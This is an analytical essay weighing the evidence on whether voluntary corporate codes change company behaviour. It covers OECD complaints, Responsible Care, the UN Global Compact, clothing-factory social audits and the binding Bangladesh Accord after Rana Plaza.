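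In *Uma avaliação da participação do Brasil nas Diretrizes da OCDE* (2021), a study of Brazil, Mueller and Roviello found that shares in 12 companies fell by an average of 1.2% over three days, from the day before the complaint to the day after. This is a lot of money for a large company, and they call the result strong evidence that complaints impose a cost.

The evidence is weaker than the three-day result suggests, because Mueller and Roviello tested ten periods around the complaint and only this one gave a significant result. Even then, it was significant on only one of their two statistical tests (p = 0.042, versus p = 0.118 on the other). If complaints had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The ten periods overlap, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than 40%, but it is still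 well above 5%. Mueller and Roviello defend the result by saying that it agrees with what they found for companies worldwide.

About half of the companies in the Brazilian sample lost value and half gained. Two mining companies, Kinross and Vale, had the largest losses. Kinross agreed to repair damaged homes near its mine, although nobody had found a link between its explosives and the damage. That fits the idea that financial pressure leads to concessions, but it is a single case. Vale faced a complaint in January 2020 about the collapse of its dam at Brumadinho. Mueller and Roviello argue that investors had already taken the disaster into account by then. But the complaint came around the first anniversary of the collapse, when other news about it could have moved the shares.

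A larger study, *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?* (Engelen, Enneking and colleagues, 2025), found no share-price penalty. It examined 225 accusations in the press against companies from richer countries over their conduct in poorer ones. Share prices fell by an average of 0.04% over three days, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given how much individual results varied, the true average fall is unlikely to be more than about 0.3%. The study also found no effect in weekly or monthly prices, or in cases where an NGO had published a report or a newspaper had named the company in its headline.

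Engelen and colleagues cite a possible reason from earlier research, which found that investors punish companies for cheating customers or shareholders but hardly react when the victims are outsiders who do no business with the company. Most people who bring complaints about pollution or forced evictions are outsiders. The larger study makes it doubtful that most companies need to worry about their share price when someone files an OECD complaint, although a complaint might do more damage than a newspaper story because a government office examines it.

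Pressure from particular investors may matter more than the market's average reaction. When the British mining company Vedanta refused to take part in a complaint about its activities on sacred land in India, a group of institutional investors sold their shares, according to Mueller and Roviello. Some large funds, including Norway's oil fund, consult NCP statements when deciding where to invest. A company that depends on such investors has a reason to cooperate even if its share price hardly moves.

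Campaigns can also put pressure on a company, but complainants may have to suspend them to negotiate. Shell agreed to mediation over oil spills in the Niger Delta on condition that the NGOs kept the complaint private and out of their campaigns. The NGOs refused because they saw campaigning as their main way to apply pressure. Companies have a reasonable case for confidentiality, because they are unlikely to make frank offers that the other side may publish. In nine of the 81 environmental complaints, NCPs reported that NGOs had deliberately disclosed confidential discussions.

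#### Government support

Governments have more direct ways to put pressure on companies. After the mining company China Gold declined to take part in a complaint, the Canadian NCP said that the government would take this into account if the company applied for export finance or enhanced trade support. The effect of such a warning would depend on how much a company needs that help.

This kind of pressure is uncommon because few NCPs report complaints to the officials who decide on such support. OECD Watch says too many NCPs passively host discussions and don't ask their governments to impose consequences. Governments could change that without giving NCPs new legal powers, because they already decide which companies to support.

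### Whether determinations help

A determination against a company could put it in breach of a loan contract if the lender made following the Guidelines a condition of the loan. The company might also lose government tenders, or the right to describe its activities as environmentally sustainable under European Union rules. Supporters of determinations argue that these risks give companies a reason to settle, just as the prospect of a trial encourages people to settle lawsuits.

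The environmental complaints seem to contradict this. Ten NCPs issued determinations in 21 of them, 11 against the company, nine in its favour and one inconclusive. On average, agreement rates at these ten NCPs were roughly half those at the 13 that issued none. Determinations may make agreement less likely. An NGO that expects a public finding in its favour has less reason to accept a confidential compromise, particularly if it wants the case to set an example for other companies.

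But the comparison is biased against determinations, because NCPs usually issue them only after talks have failed. An NCP that was willing to issue determinations but reached agreement in every complaint would never have needed to, so it would count among the 13. Sorting NCPs this way therefore puts some of the most successful mediators in the group without determinations, even if determinations have no effect on negotiations. The bias could be large, because NCPs averaged fewer than four complaints each.

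The NCPs also handle different disputes. Complainants who want a public determination will look for an NCP that issues them if they can, and some may never have wanted to settle. A fair test would compare similar complaints before and after an NCP began issuing determinations, but most NCPs have probably received too few complaints to do this well.

Brazil's NCP shows that refusing to issue determinations does not guarantee agreement. It says its role is to help parties agree, not to judge companies. Yet by early 2021, only about 9% of its 22 concluded complaints had ended in an agreement within the OECD process, according to Mueller and Roviello. More than three quarters had not reached mediation. Some complainants settled with companies directly, so the 9% understates how many disputes ended in a deal.

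Agreement rates are also a poor measure of whether determinations help complainants. When a company refuses to negotiate, a determination may be the only useful result. In human rights cases, complainants have often received no remedy when the NCP had no mandate to issue determinations. Uber's drivers got a detailed public finding about pay and deactivation, which they can use in future negotiations, campaigns or court cases. An NCP that only mediated would have had to close their complaint without saying whether Uber had done anything wrong.

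How an NCP decides whether to issue a determination may matter too. The UK NCP undertakes to issue one whenever mediation fails or the parties can't agree to it, so companies know that refusing or abandoning mediation will lead to a public ruling. The Dutch NCP told the bank ING that it would consider the bank's behaviour during failed talks when deciding whether to issue a determination. That gives a company a reason to negotiate seriously, but it could also let a company avoid a finding about serious harm by cooperating in the talks. The British approach seems better for complainants because they can expect a ruling if mediation fails or never starts.

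## Codes without penalties: Responsible Care and the UN Global Compact

Researchers can compare members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code, with non-members, which they cannot do for the OECD Guidelines. Most chemical firms never joined, and since 1987 US law has required the larger plants in both groups to report their toxic releases.

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster, and its members ratified it in October 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe the fall in public trust that led to it. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also found that people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

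### What members had to do

Firms must adopt Responsible Care to belong to the association. The original version had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from plant safety to relations with neighbours. These practices required certain activities but did not specify results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

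Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on meetings where chief executives compared their companies' progress, in the hope of embarrassing those who had fallen behind.

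Outsiders found it hard to check on members. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded and 17% of those answered every question, about one in ten overall. When the group tried again in 1998, two years after the association introduced voluntary reviews by other companies, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

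### Pollution

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with the rest of the chemical industry from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the smallest accidental spill that triggers emergency rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then adjusted for the type of plant:

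*relative emissions = weighted emissions − weighted emissions predicted for a plant of that size, in that line of business, in that year*

King and Lenox counted a firm as improving if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next. Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all permanent differences between firms. That method estimates the code's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the code slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

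King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. From 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members' rate of improvement stayed about the same. They suggest that the code may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it, in which case their comparison understates its effect. Over the decade, the whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

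Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The data on plant size were unreliable too. King and Lenox had to estimate size for most years, partly from a production figure that plants reported inconsistently. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study of the code, says that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

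The final version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 and deals more directly with selection effects. On average, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three and a half years of that decline.

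Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached that figure with instrumental variables. For firms with several plants, they used the characteristics of the firm's other plants. In their example, pressure from New Jersey regulators might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, since it would have to clean up there anyway, but should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. For the full sample, they used whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and how common participation was in its part of the industry.

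The Louisiana example depends on Dow's plants being independent of one another. If Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution there would fall for reasons unrelated to the code, and the code would look more effective than it was. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the code would look less effective. Statistical checks can detect some of these problems but cannot rule them all out.

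The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. The early version, with 2,735 plants, found no reduction in pollution per employee, and several variants of the analysis found increases of 7% to 9% when air pollution was weighted by toxicity. The published estimate is a 15.1% increase in pollution intensity. Together, the two studies are good evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in its first decade, and weaker evidence that it made pollution worse.

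Responsible Care could have made pollution worse by protecting members from blame. King and Lenox argue that a company can use membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident or lawsuit it can point to the code as proof that it took the environment seriously. Free riders get the same protection as long as outsiders cannot identify them.

The industry may still have got the better reputation it wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accidents did to other companies increased after a major crisis and fell once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Members could therefore have benefited from a better shared reputation without the code reducing their pollution.

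### Accidents

The same code seems to have done better on safety, at least at first. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, covering 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants per year, a reduction of 69%.

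This is a very large effect, and it depends heavily on the correction for which firms joined. In the raw data, member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants per year, more than the 1.12 at other plants. By the model's estimate, members would have had 4.31 without the code, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. Members ran larger and dirtier plants, so they probably would have had more accidents than average, but four times as many is a large assumption. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched plants on their recorded characteristics, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

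Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's correction relies on hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already forced companies to control. A company that emitted a lot of them had to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care would add little to its costs. They found that such companies were more likely to join. But Li and colleagues, using data from 1995 to 2010, found that a company's share of these pollutants did not significantly predict membership. They also found no significant effect of the code on accidents.

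#### Who bears the cost

A code might reduce accidents but not pollution because, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue, companies bear much of the cost of an accident themselves. They may face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and their workers have an interest in preventing another accident. Closer attention from senior managers can make a plant safer without much new equipment, but cutting pollution often means redesigning the production process or installing expensive controls. Several of the chemicals that plants had to report were otherwise unregulated, so a company that released less of them might gain nothing.

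This is plausible, but self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because companies outside the code also pay for their accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the code increased attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign a safety report and faced questions from their peers at quarterly regional meetings, and plants had to carry out their own safety audits.

Li and colleagues use self-interest to explain nearly the opposite result. They suggest that by the later years every chemical company had good reason to follow sensible safety practices, so members no longer stood out. Both accounts can be true if Responsible Care led its members to adopt practices earlier than they otherwise would have, and most of the industry would eventually have adopted them anyway. The code would then have prevented accidents in the meantime but made no permanent difference.

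Fatal accidents are a partial test of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation. They presumably cost companies the most, so if the explanation is right, the code should have reduced them at least as much as other accidents. The estimated reduction was more than half, from 1.10 to 0.50 per 100 member plants per year, but with so few deaths it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A better test would be whether members cut pollutants that expose them to fines or lawsuits more than they cut other pollutants.

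### Compulsory certification

By 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Members could no longer claim to be doing much beyond what the law required of other companies. The association responded by making certification compulsory. From 2005 independent auditors had to certify each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had to renew the certificate every three years.

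If companies neglected pollution because cutting it brought them little benefit, outside checks should have made more difference to pollution than to accidents. The apparent support for this in the 2013 paper, a preliminary draft, depended on measuring emissions in pounds. After certification began, average air emissions fell by about 31,000 pounds more per plant for members than for non-members. But member plants had started with more than twice the emissions, so an equal percentage cut would have removed more pounds from them. The difference in proportional terms was not significant.

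Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) published the final study under the same title. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, corrected for which firms had joined, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held across several versions of the analysis. Some later work still cites the draft as evidence that outside monitoring made Responsible Care effective, but the published study doesn't support that.

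The results for accidents are similar. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare. In the larger sample of their 2014 draft, member plants had only 23 accidents in the six years after certification began. The draft's margin of error was so wide that certification could have cut members' accidents by about half without producing a significant result.

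So the evidence on certification doesn't support the prediction that outside checks would matter more for pollution. It doesn't refute the argument about costs either, because auditors checked that a company had a management system and was making progress towards goals it had set for itself, without holding it to a particular level of emissions. As with the Canadian version of the code, a plant could have all the right procedures and still pollute heavily.

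Outside audits may work better in other programmes. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But plants choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on companies that had joined years earlier. Some of the standard's apparent success may therefore be a selection effect.

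### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* is more favourable. It reports that member companies have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6%, greenhouse gas intensity by 14% and sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39%. About 1,200 member facilities undergo independent audits.

These figures may be accurate, but they don't show what the code achieved. They have no starting dates, so a reader can't tell how long the 6% change took. They also don't cover companies outside the association, which may have improved as much or more, as King and Lenox found they did in the 1990s.

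Several of the figures measure intensity, which normally means emissions per unit of output. A company that cut its greenhouse gas intensity by 14% while increasing production by 20% would emit about 3% more in total (0.86 × 1.20 = 1.03). Intensity fairly measures how efficiently a plant runs, but people who live nearby are exposed to its total emissions.

The association could help settle the question by giving researchers its membership records. Li and colleagues say it refused despite repeated calls and emails, so they had to assume that any firm that belonged in both 2001 and 2005 had also belonged in the years between.

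### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact asks even less of its members than early Responsible Care did. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, announced it in 1999, and it began work in 2000. It now has ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Membership grew from 400 companies in 2002 to more than 10,000 by April 2020, according to Thrall's *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (2021).

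Almost any company can join the UN Global Compact. The company's chief executive signs a letter supporting the principles, and the company pays an annual fee that Thrall puts at no more than $20,000 even for the largest firms. It must then publish an annual progress report. The UN sets no targets and does not check whether the reports are true. The Compact removes companies that fail to report, but for most of its first decade a new member could go four years without reporting before being removed. In 2009 the Compact cut that to two years.

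The Compact's founders chose this design deliberately. John Ruggie, the political scientist who devised it, described its core as a "learning forum" in which companies would share examples of good practice, and good practices would displace bad ones. Georg Kell, its executive director, said the Compact kept its entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. Critics called the result "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag, because companies could use their association with the UN to look responsible without changing what they did.

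Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested these competing views on 2,950 American companies between 2000 and 2010. They used yearly ratings by KLD, a firm that scored companies for investors and recorded "strengths" and "concerns" separately. They treat the strengths as mostly cheap to acquire and the concerns as expensive to remove.

| | Strengths (mostly cheap) | Concerns (mostly costly) |
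|---|---|---|
| Environment | Recycling or pollution prevention programmes | Hazardous waste, substantial emissions |
| Human rights and labour | A human rights policy, openness about overseas suppliers | Major controversies over labour standards in the supply chain |
| Change after joining, compared with non-members | 1.13 more strengths | 0.53 more concerns |

Members therefore gained about one strength each, but they also gained concerns, which an effective code should have reduced. The distinction between easy and difficult improvements is reasonable. Berliner and Prakash cite earlier research in which KLD's environmental concerns tracked companies' pollution and legal compliance, while its strengths did not.

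Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, though, and the Compact later removed four of them for not reporting. Companies that join may attract more scrutiny, in which case KLD would record more concerns about them even if their conduct stayed the same. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found no sign that concerns about members received more attention than concerns about other companies. The increase in concerns also remained when they compared each member with five companies of similar size and profits.

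As a further check, they used an instrumental variable, the number of other companies in the same industry, in the United States and seven other countries, that had joined. The instrument's validity is doubtful. If campaigners turn their attention to the oil industry, for example, more oil companies may join the Compact for protection while KLD records more concerns about the whole industry. The finding that members did not improve on costly matters is more secure than the finding that membership made them worse.

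Berliner and Prakash attribute the Compact's failure to its lack of monitoring and enforcement. They support this partly with the 2013 draft on Responsible Care, whose main result was dropped before publication. Their data on the Compact can show that learning and peer influence weren't enough, but not that audits would have been enough.

#### Answering accusations

Thrall thinks that researchers have been measuring the wrong things. Writing a human rights policy is so easy that it proves little, while improving conditions at a distant supplier may take years and is only partly under the company's control. He studied an intermediate step, whether companies publicly answer accusations of abuse. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO, collects accusations from campaigners, unions and local communities and asks the companies to respond. Answering carries some risk because it can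 draw more attention to the accusation.

By Thrall's most conservative estimate, Compact members among the world's largest multinationals were 14.6 percentage points more likely than non-members to respond to accusations, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Members were still more likely to respond when he compared them with non-members facing the same charge from the same accuser, using accusations that named at least four companies.

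This partly conflicts with Berliner and Prakash, since it suggests that even a code without monitoring can change something that matters to the people affected, and ratings could easily miss that change. Results may also depend on who owns the company. *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* (Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, 2020) describes research in which private firms in the Compact significantly reduced their number of negative social and environmental incidents.

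But Thrall's point about slow supply chains doesn't explain the earlier findings. Many of the environmental concerns in KLD's ratings were about companies' own operations, which they control directly. Members' scores also got worse, whereas slow reform would have left them unchanged.

Thrall also measured whether companies replied publicly to accusations, not whether they put anything right, and a company can reply by denying everything. Members often mentioned their link with the UN in their replies, even when it had nothing to do with the accusation. Thrall takes this as support for his theory that the UN's good name makes it safer for companies to engage with their critics, though those critics could fairly call it bluewashing.

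## Factory codes in the clothing trade and the binding Bangladesh Accord

Most clothing brands own few factories or none, so their codes mainly set out how suppliers must treat workers. A brand can stop buying from a supplier that ignores its code. Neither Responsible Care nor the Global Compact in practice used a similar threat against poor conduct.

Brands began writing these codes in the early 1990s, after reports of child labour and dangerous conditions in their suppliers' factories. By the mid-2000s, Nike had about 24,000 employees, while the more than 800 factories that made its products, in 51 countries, employed over 600,000 people (Locke, Qin and Brause, *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, 2006). Many governments in these countries did little to enforce their own labour laws, so brands paid for inspections, which became known as social audits. Type Investigations' *The Factory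 Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020) traces the idea to the financial audit. According to Human Rights Watch, the auditing industry puts its own revenue at US$300 million a year or more.

### How an audit works and where it fails

An audit often takes only a day or two. The brand, or the factory itself, hires an auditing firm and agrees a date. The auditors walk through the building, check wage and working-hour records, interview some workers and give the managers a list of violations to correct. Someone may return later to see whether the managers have corrected them.

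Managers who know the date of an audit can unlock exits, send under-age workers home and coach the rest on what to say. They can also keep two sets of books, one with the real hours and wages and one for the auditors. Auditors often interview workers inside the factory, and the workers know that after a bad result the factory could lose orders and they could lose their jobs. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) compiles cases of such deception from India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Recruiters who supply workers may also hide their own abuses from the factory's managers.

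Auditors also have a reason not to look too hard, since an auditing firm that upsets its clients may lose them. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they had visited the factory before, and when they had less training. Better factories may be more willing to pay for their own audits, which could explain part of the payment result, but a conflict of interest would also produce it.

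Unannounced visits and better-trained auditors would help with all this but would not change what the brand itself does. Its compliance staff may tell a factory to limit overtime while its buyers change an order late and refuse to move the deadline. A May 2026 report by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour rights groups, and the Swiss organisation Public Eye accused fashion companies of keeping suppliers' prices unsustainably low. A factory that spends money on following the code can't expect much back, either. *Does Compliance Pay?*, by Distelhorst and Locke, found that suppliers who came into compliance received only about 4% more in annual orders.

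Suppliers with several customers often have to follow several codes. Locke and colleagues heard of factories that moved their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming, because each code specified a different position.

### What the audit records show

Nike gave Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, and his colleagues the records of its own audits. One type of audit gave factories a percentage score for their labour practices, and another graded them from A to D. The researchers concluded that monitoring alone had produced "only limited results", despite Nike's considerable spending on it. Locke later reported that conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or worsened.

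These records include no unaudited factories for comparison, so conditions might have become even worse without Nike's code. Even so, the records show no steady improvement.

Conditions did seem to improve where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule their work and raise quality. Excessive overtime often comes from poor planning, which an auditor can record but not fix. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) covers a programme in which Nike taught suppliers "lean" manufacturing, a way of organising production with less waste and more responsibility for workers. Its difference-in-differences analysis of more than 300 factories in 11 countries found that violations of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points. Health and safety did not improve. Lean production gives a factory a business reason to keep skilled workers content, but probably not to invest in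 safety measures such as fire doors.

Locke's work mostly accepted the audits as accurate. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University later examined how many were reliable. More than half of 31,652 audits in China and India over seven years relied on falsified or unreliable information, according to The Fashion Law. The unreliable audits recorded shorter working hours than the others, so a brand that chose suppliers by their audit results would have rewarded some of them for lying. The true share may be higher, since the best forgeries presumably went unnoticed.

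Kuruvilla and three co-authors also studied the Chinese suppliers of two brands, one in clothing and one in home products. According to Harvard Business School's summary, *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, suppliers with good audit scores had no fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security, and neither did those that had worked with the brand for years or sold it much of their output. This is the gap that Bromley and Powell described between carrying out a policy and achieving its goal. Audits in Pakistan still fail to protect garment workers from underpayment, according to Swagath (2026) in *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says*.

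In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) studied more than 1,000 factories that supplied Gap between 2010 and 2019. They compared factories that had narrowly failed an audit with factories that had narrowly passed. A difference of a point or two is largely luck, so the two groups should be alike except for their rating. While Gap took a cooperative approach, failing made no difference to a factory's later compliance. After Gap added the threat of penalties, factories that failed went on to improve.

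That is better evidence than a comparison of members and non-members, because factories did not choose which side of the line they fell on. But it still depends on later audits, and the risk of losing orders gives a supplier more reason both to fix problems and to hide them.

### The audits before Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, housed five clothing factories. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in the building. Managers sent the workers back inside the next morning, and it collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people.

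The German firm TÜV Rheinland had inspected one of the factories in the building, Phantom Apparels, in 2012 under a code that European retailers shared, and Bureau Veritas had inspected another, New Wave Style, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Neither firm checked whether the building was structurally sound, because the codes did not require it and social auditors are not structural engineers. Campaigners say that TÜV Rheinland's report nevertheless described the construction as good. They complained to the German National Contact Point in 2016, and the case closed two years later without an agreement.

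Audits can fail even when the checklist covers the hazard. In September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors. Auditors had certified the factory a few weeks earlier under SA8000, a well-known labour standard that covers fire safety.

### What the Accord required

Unions were already asking brands to sign a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh before the collapse, but only two had done so by the end of 2012. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh came into force in May 2013 with 43 brands from 13 countries, according to *Thirteen years on* (2026) by IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that negotiated the Accord. It grew to about 200 brands and more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that later represented the unions.

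No brand had to sign, so in that sense the Accord began like any voluntary code. But it was a contract, and a brand that signed took on duties that the unions could enforce:

- It had to open its suppliers to engineers who answered to a committee of brands and unions in equal numbers. The engineers' reports and each factory's repair plan were public.
- It had to make suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines, and stop buying from any that refused after warnings.
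- It had to agree prices or other terms that allowed suppliers to afford the repairs.
- If it broke these promises, the unions could take it to arbitration, and courts in most countries would enforce the award.

The duty on prices addressed the possibility that a brand's own buying could make factories unsafe, which audits do not examine. The duty to stop buying was collective, so a supplier excluded under the Accord lost every signatory as a customer and could not replace one with another.

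### How much factories repaired

By April 2023, factories had completed 91% of the repairs required by the first inspections, according to *Safety Remediation Progress* (2023) from the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the inspections in 2020. The average overstates progress, because only 515 of the 1,701 inspected factories, about 30%, had finished every repair on their first list. A factory may complete dozens of cheap repairs, such as removing locks from doors, long before it pays for sprinklers.

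The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) says inspectors had verified the repair of 81% of 156,325 safety problems by the end of June. Factories said they had fixed another 7%, which leaves nearly 19,000 problems unrepaired even by the factories' own account. Inspectors had confirmed only about half of the required work on fire suppression systems, 13 years after the Accord began. The Council now uses a different method, so these newer figures can't show whether progress has slowed.

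Boilers are further behind. Factories reported fixing 73% of the problems, but inspectors had verified only 13%. Most of that gap is probably a backlog, since routine follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. Factories have dealt with the most dangerous cases faster. Of 641 boilers with critical defects, they had repaired 51% and shut down the other 49%, some permanently.

The Accord began covering boilers late because the original agreement left them to the government. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed several people. Accord engineers had inspected the site, and it had finished all its fire and structural repairs except the sprinklers, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*. The Accord was far better enforced than the codes at Rana Plaza, but like them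 it could only fix the hazards it covered.

### The arbitration cases

In 2016 the unions brought claims against two brands. The unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had not negotiated terms that let the suppliers pay for the work, according to Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018.

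The second brand agreed to pay US$2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). That is at most about $13,000 per factory. The terms keep both brands' names secret. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018), so it never ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract.

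Even so, these payments are among the clearest examples of a code changing what companies did. The brands had already signed, but they paid only after the deadlines had passed and the unions had used the arbitration clause. An OECD complaint could not have forced either brand to take part. The unions brought cases against only two of some 200 brands, perhaps because most of the others kept their promises, or because unions could rarely afford to sue. In these two cases, the law firm Covington represented the unions without charge.

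### The Alliance

Several large North American retailers refused to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. It had 29 members, including Walmart, Gap and Target. The two schemes used similar engineering standards and differed mainly in who could enforce the brands' promises.

| | Ordinary social audit | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the agreement | A brand and its supplier | Brands and unions | Brands |
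| Are the results public? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| If a supplier won't make repairs | The brand decides what to do | All signatories stop buying | All members stop buying |
| If a brand breaks its promise | Usually nothing | Unions can go to arbitration | Other members can act, but unions cannot |

When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, compared with about 90% for the Accord at the time. Labour groups accused the Alliance of exaggerating its progress, and the two schemes shared hundreds of factories, so some repairs were common to both. Still, the similarity weakens the case that the unions' power to sue explains the Accord's results.

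Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial of safety committees under the Alliance. The committees bring managers and workers together to look for hazards. Boudreau found that the retailers' programme, which lasted about six months, produced small improvements in objective measures of safety and did not reduce wages, employment or productivity.

The benefits went mostly to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This agrees with Locke's findings at Nike, where pressure did little for suppliers who lacked the skill to respond. The retailers got these results without giving unions a contract to enforce. But the trial can't show what would keep brands using their power, because its retailers had agreed to take part.

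### Was it the disaster?

A sceptic could argue that the Accord worked because of Rana Plaza. The collapse killed more than 1,100 people and drew intense publicity, foreign governments and lenders offered money, and brands were desperate to repair their reputations. On this view, almost any scheme started in May 2013 would have done well, and the Alliance's record comes close to proving it.

The disaster explains why brands signed. Nearly all of them had declined the chance to sign before it, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory near Dhaka killed more than 100 workers in November 2012. It explains what happened years later less convincingly, because publicity fades and the expensive repairs came late. The two arbitration settlements came more than four years after the collapse. The money is not a separate cause either, since the contract obliged brands to make repairs affordable and some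 of the money came from enforcing it.

Factories that supplied neither group of brands are a useful comparison, because they worked in the same country after the same disaster. The government inspected many of them under its own programme, and they made repairs much more slowly. But they tended to be smaller and poorer, with customers who cared less about safety, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the Accord. In October 2025 a fire at a clothing factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people. According to the International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025), its inspections covered neither site, as far as its staff knew. One fire is weak evidence about factories in general, but it shows that the memory of Rana Plaza had not made every workplace safe.

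The Accord and the Alliance both used competent engineers, published their results and threatened suppliers with the loss of many customers at once. These shared features probably account for most of what the two schemes achieved. The Gap study supports this, since it found that penalties for suppliers mattered even without a union contract. The Accord's arbitration added a way to enforce the brands' own commitments when they fell behind. Two schemes are too few to measure how much arbitration contributed, but it would matter most once public attention had moved on.

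### The successor agreements

The first Accord lasted five years, and a second followed in 2018. By then some Bangladeshi factory owners, with government support, wanted the inspectors gone. Under threat of closure, the brands and unions agreed in 2019 to hand the daily work to the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners help govern, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council*. This gave the inspected companies a say over the inspectors, which the original design had deliberately avoided. The contract between brands and unions remained in place.

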